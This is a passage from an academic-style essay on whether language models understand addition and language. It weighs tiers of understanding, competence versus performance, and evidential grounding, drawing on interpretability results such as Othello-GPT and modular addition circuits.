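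The adding model meets Davies's standard for some rules. The same features handle every sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, so the model tacitly knows that such sums end in 5. No single part handles all sums, which suggests that the model doesn't tacitly know how to add. But a device that adds by carrying digits also has several parts, including a table of single-digit sums. If its whole procedure counts as one mechanism, it is hard to see why the adding model's combined rules shouldn't count as one too.

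### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding consists in grasping how things are connected rather than just accumulating facts. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and link each to a type of mechanism.

| Tier | What the model connects | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature, stored as a direction in activation space | The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
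| State-of-the-world | Things and the facts about them | Weights that link features, or an internal model that the network updates | The board in Othello-GPT |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit that computes the answers | Modular addition by rotation |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet activates on descriptions of the bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, and it activates most strongly only when the bridge is present. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Like other steering experiments, this one shows that the feature can affect the output but reveals less about the model's normal processing.

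For the middle tier, Beckmann and Queloz discuss an objection based on climate models. Someone could train a classifier to find jet streams in a climate model's variables, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. They think Othello-GPT differs because of the results of linear probes and edits, and because the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together. They admit they haven't shown that the network uses the spatial arrangement of these directions.

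These points support the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board, but they don't fully answer the objection. Altering the simulated winds that make up a jet stream in a climate model would also change the model's forecast in sensible ways. Someone who denies that the climate model understands anything can therefore accept the evidence about Othello-GPT and still deny that it understands the game.

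The highest tier requires a circuit that replaces many separate facts with one procedure. Beckmann and Queloz include the network that learned modular addition, because it replaced memorised sums with a method that also works for new ones. They exclude induction heads, because completing a repeated name doesn't unify any facts. They call the addition network's understanding "crystallised", meaning it formed during training and no longer changes. They treat "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle while working on a problem, as a separate question.

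### Good circuits among shortcuts

A model that has a mechanism from the highest tier may not rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz call language models a "motley mix" in which memorised text, rules of thumb and general circuits run in parallel, with little central control. Even Othello-GPT has special rules alongside its representation of the board. For example, some of its neurons track how far the game has progressed, and these help the model favour moves that are common late in a game.

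They cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who separated some of these mechanisms by distinguishing weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind made models worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved their logical reasoning.

Shortcuts can also override a circuit that works correctly. In studies of syllogisms, researchers found a circuit that processed logical form correctly, but other mechanisms responded to whether the statements were plausible. For example, if all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions (assuming there are apples). Models were less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one about apples and fruit.

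Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model can understand, in the sense they use, without deserving the trust we give to people who understand. People also use shortcuts, but they can override them and look for a few principles that explain many cases.

By this standard, the adding model has at least some principled understanding. Its last-digit rules cover far more sums than anyone would need to list, but the model as a whole seems to be a collection of tricks. The number of parts can't be decisive, though, because the modular addition network also combines five scores, none of which is reliable enough alone. Those five scores are unified because they all follow one formula.

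Whether the adding model understands addition in this sense therefore depends on how researchers describe its rules. If the rules are parts of a rotation on several circles, as Kantamneni and Tegmark propose for real language models, a single principle may cover them. If they are independent rules of thumb, as Nikankin and colleagues propose, no single principle does.

### Competence and performance

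If a system has a circuit that does a task well but sometimes uses a shortcut instead, it is hard to classify the system as simply having or lacking the ability. Cognitive scientists, following Chomsky (1965), distinguish competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student can perform well without competence by cheating, and a competent student may fail because of anxiety.

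Researchers often point out that a model's success may not reflect competence, but they are less ready to acknowledge that a competent model may fail. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can cause a competent model to fail.

A model can fail a test of a capacity because the task makes an unrelated demand. Hu and Frank (2024) tested grammar by asking models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence. They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The comparison often gave better results, because it didn't require the models to make an explicit judgement about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from false-belief tests. A model without training in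 conversation may be unable to answer in the required format, yet give the right continuation a higher probability.

Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons between models and people. An earlier study found that people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

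Another factor is the amount of computation a model can use before it answers. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as researchers choose. In one test, the model had to fill the gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars to make lamps: "had to get larger jars because the \_\_\_\_ were too big". It chose "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Its weights were the same both times, so the first answer didn't show that it lacked the ability.

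The third factor is interference from another mechanism, as when memorised answers masked the rotation algorithm in the modular addition network. The syllogism circuit could be another example.

Interference is a problem for this definition of competence. If ideal conditions include removing every competing mechanism, any network that contains a useful circuit counts as competent, even if that circuit never determines an answer. Giving a student more time or a pencil seems a fair way to test what they can do, but deleting whatever leads them to wrong answers does not. A how-explanation can show that interference caused an error, but researchers still have to decide which conditions are fair.

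Researchers should at least apply the same rule to models and people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other systems against an exaggerated idea of human competence. A researcher might require near-perfect grammar from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. If a person can have a capacity and still make some errors because other processes interfere, the same may be true of a model.

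### Methods that people don't use

Millière and Rathkopf call a second bias "mechanistic chauvinism". It is the assumption that when a model succeeds by a different method from people, its method can't be general. In their example, a model with a general algorithm for adding is competent even if no human adds that way, but a model that only looks up sums in a giant table isn't, because it can't handle sums that aren't in the table.

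Humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, so research has to start from human abilities. Millière and Rathkopf accept this, but they treat human abilities as guides for the search and not as requirements. If the definition of an ability includes a fact about brains, no computer could have that ability, and experiments would be pointless. Millière and Rathkopf expect researchers to revise their ideas of an ability as they learn about the mechanisms behind it.

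The adding model does well by this standard, but that judgment depends on what counts as a new case. A complete table also gives the right sum for every pair of numbers below 100. The model might need fewer examples, though. If it had seen only a third of the 10,000 possible pairs in training, its rules could still give the other sums, while a table built from the same pairs would lack them. The last-digit rules should also work for numbers above 99, but the estimates of size might not. If the estimates fail there, the model is competent only within a limited range.

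The standard also helps assess Grzankowski's verdict on GPT-2 small, which chooses between two names by discarding the repeated one. This method might be incompetent because it lacks generality, but not because it is strange. Adding a sentence about Mary made the model much more likely to choose the wrong name, even though the sentence didn't change who received the milk.

Subject-verb agreement is a more favourable example. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a model that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce "is". Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other. These models still got agreement right when other words came between the two. In separate experiments, erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations made it worse at agreement. Together, these results are better evidence of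 competence than either alone, because the first shows that the ability extends to new cases and the second shows that models use the relevant information. But they come from different studies, so they don't establish both points for any one model.

### Does the process depend on meaning?

A general method may still not be enough for understanding language. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) proposes a necessary condition for semantic understanding, called the Functioning Criterion. The meanings of a system's internal states, and the relations between those meanings, must causally explain how the system works. Titus leaves open whether understanding also requires something else, such as consciousness.

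According to Titus, the behaviour of language models has a simpler explanation, the Statistical Hypothesis. People use words meaningfully, so the patterns in how words occur together are closely correlated with what the words mean. A system sensitive only to these patterns will therefore seem to understand.

Titus illustrates this with an experiment on human reasoning. People read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice, and tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bhatia (2017) found the same preference in simple models that represent words as vectors. The vector for Linda's description was closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller". Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's often occur near the word "feminist", so a model can produce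 this result without understanding what a feminist is.

Titus agrees that causal abstraction could provide better evidence, but has two doubts about the work by Geiger and colleagues on BERT. They compared the network with an algorithm based on meaning, but not with a rival based on word statistics. They had also trained BERT on labelled examples of the relations they were looking for, so the result doesn't show that learning to predict text is enough.

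The demand for a rival explanation is fair, but it applies to both sides. "Word statistics" isn't yet a how-explanation, because it doesn't specify any intermediate states that researchers could test. Othello-GPT also partly answers the second doubt. It was trained only to predict moves, yet edits to its encoded board changed its predictions correctly, even for positions that can't occur in a game. But a board is much simpler than the things people talk about, and Titus thinks a representation of dogs probably needs some connection to dogs, which no experiment on activations alone could establish.

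Titus's objection is weaker against the adding model. Its internal states track the size and last digit of the sum, which are properties of numbers, and this explains why it gets rare sums right as well as common ones. The Statistical Hypothesis would explain its success if it answered "95" only because that number often follows "36 + 59 =" in text. The model therefore plausibly meets the Functioning Criterion for addition, though addition is a lesser capacity than understanding a language. Real models are less clear cases because their accuracy can depend on how common an answer is in text, as GPT-4's did when it counted letters.

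### Answers without evidence

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly (2026) instead questions whether a model's outputs have the support that knowledge normally requires. A chemist who states a boiling point can usually cite a measurement or a handbook. Kelly argues that training compresses the patterns in language but loses the links between particular claims and the evidence for them. A model can therefore write a claim that looks well supported, and may even be true, without the link to evidence that would justify it. Better prediction would not by itself restore that link.

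Kelly accepts that language models have rich internal representations and criticises describing them as mere pattern matchers. But Kelly warns that a model may represent space internally without understanding it, and thinks that accounts of models as quasi-cognitive systems don't easily explain why the models' abilities often fail when the wording changes. Beckmann and Queloz have an answer to the second point, since a mix of circuits and shortcuts would produce such failures.

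The edits to the Eiffel Tower's location illustrate Kelly's main worry. Researchers can make a model say that the tower is in Rome without giving it any evidence, and readers can't tell this from the sentence. The argument is less convincing when the evidence is in the prompt. If a model reads a report and answers from it, researchers can trace the answer back to particular words, as Qin and colleagues did with statements about families. Kelly holds that the relation to evidence depends on the process that produced the output, not on its wording, so a how-explanation is the right kind of evidence for deciding such cases.

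Arithmetic is also a special case, because a sum needs no outside source. The adding model reaches 95 by steps that depend on 36 and 59 in the right way, so its answer has a basis even if the model can't describe it. Claude 3.5 Haiku described its method as carrying digits, but researchers traced different steps. A person who gave a false account of how they reached a correct sum would still have added correctly, but their account would give nobody else a reason to trust the answer.
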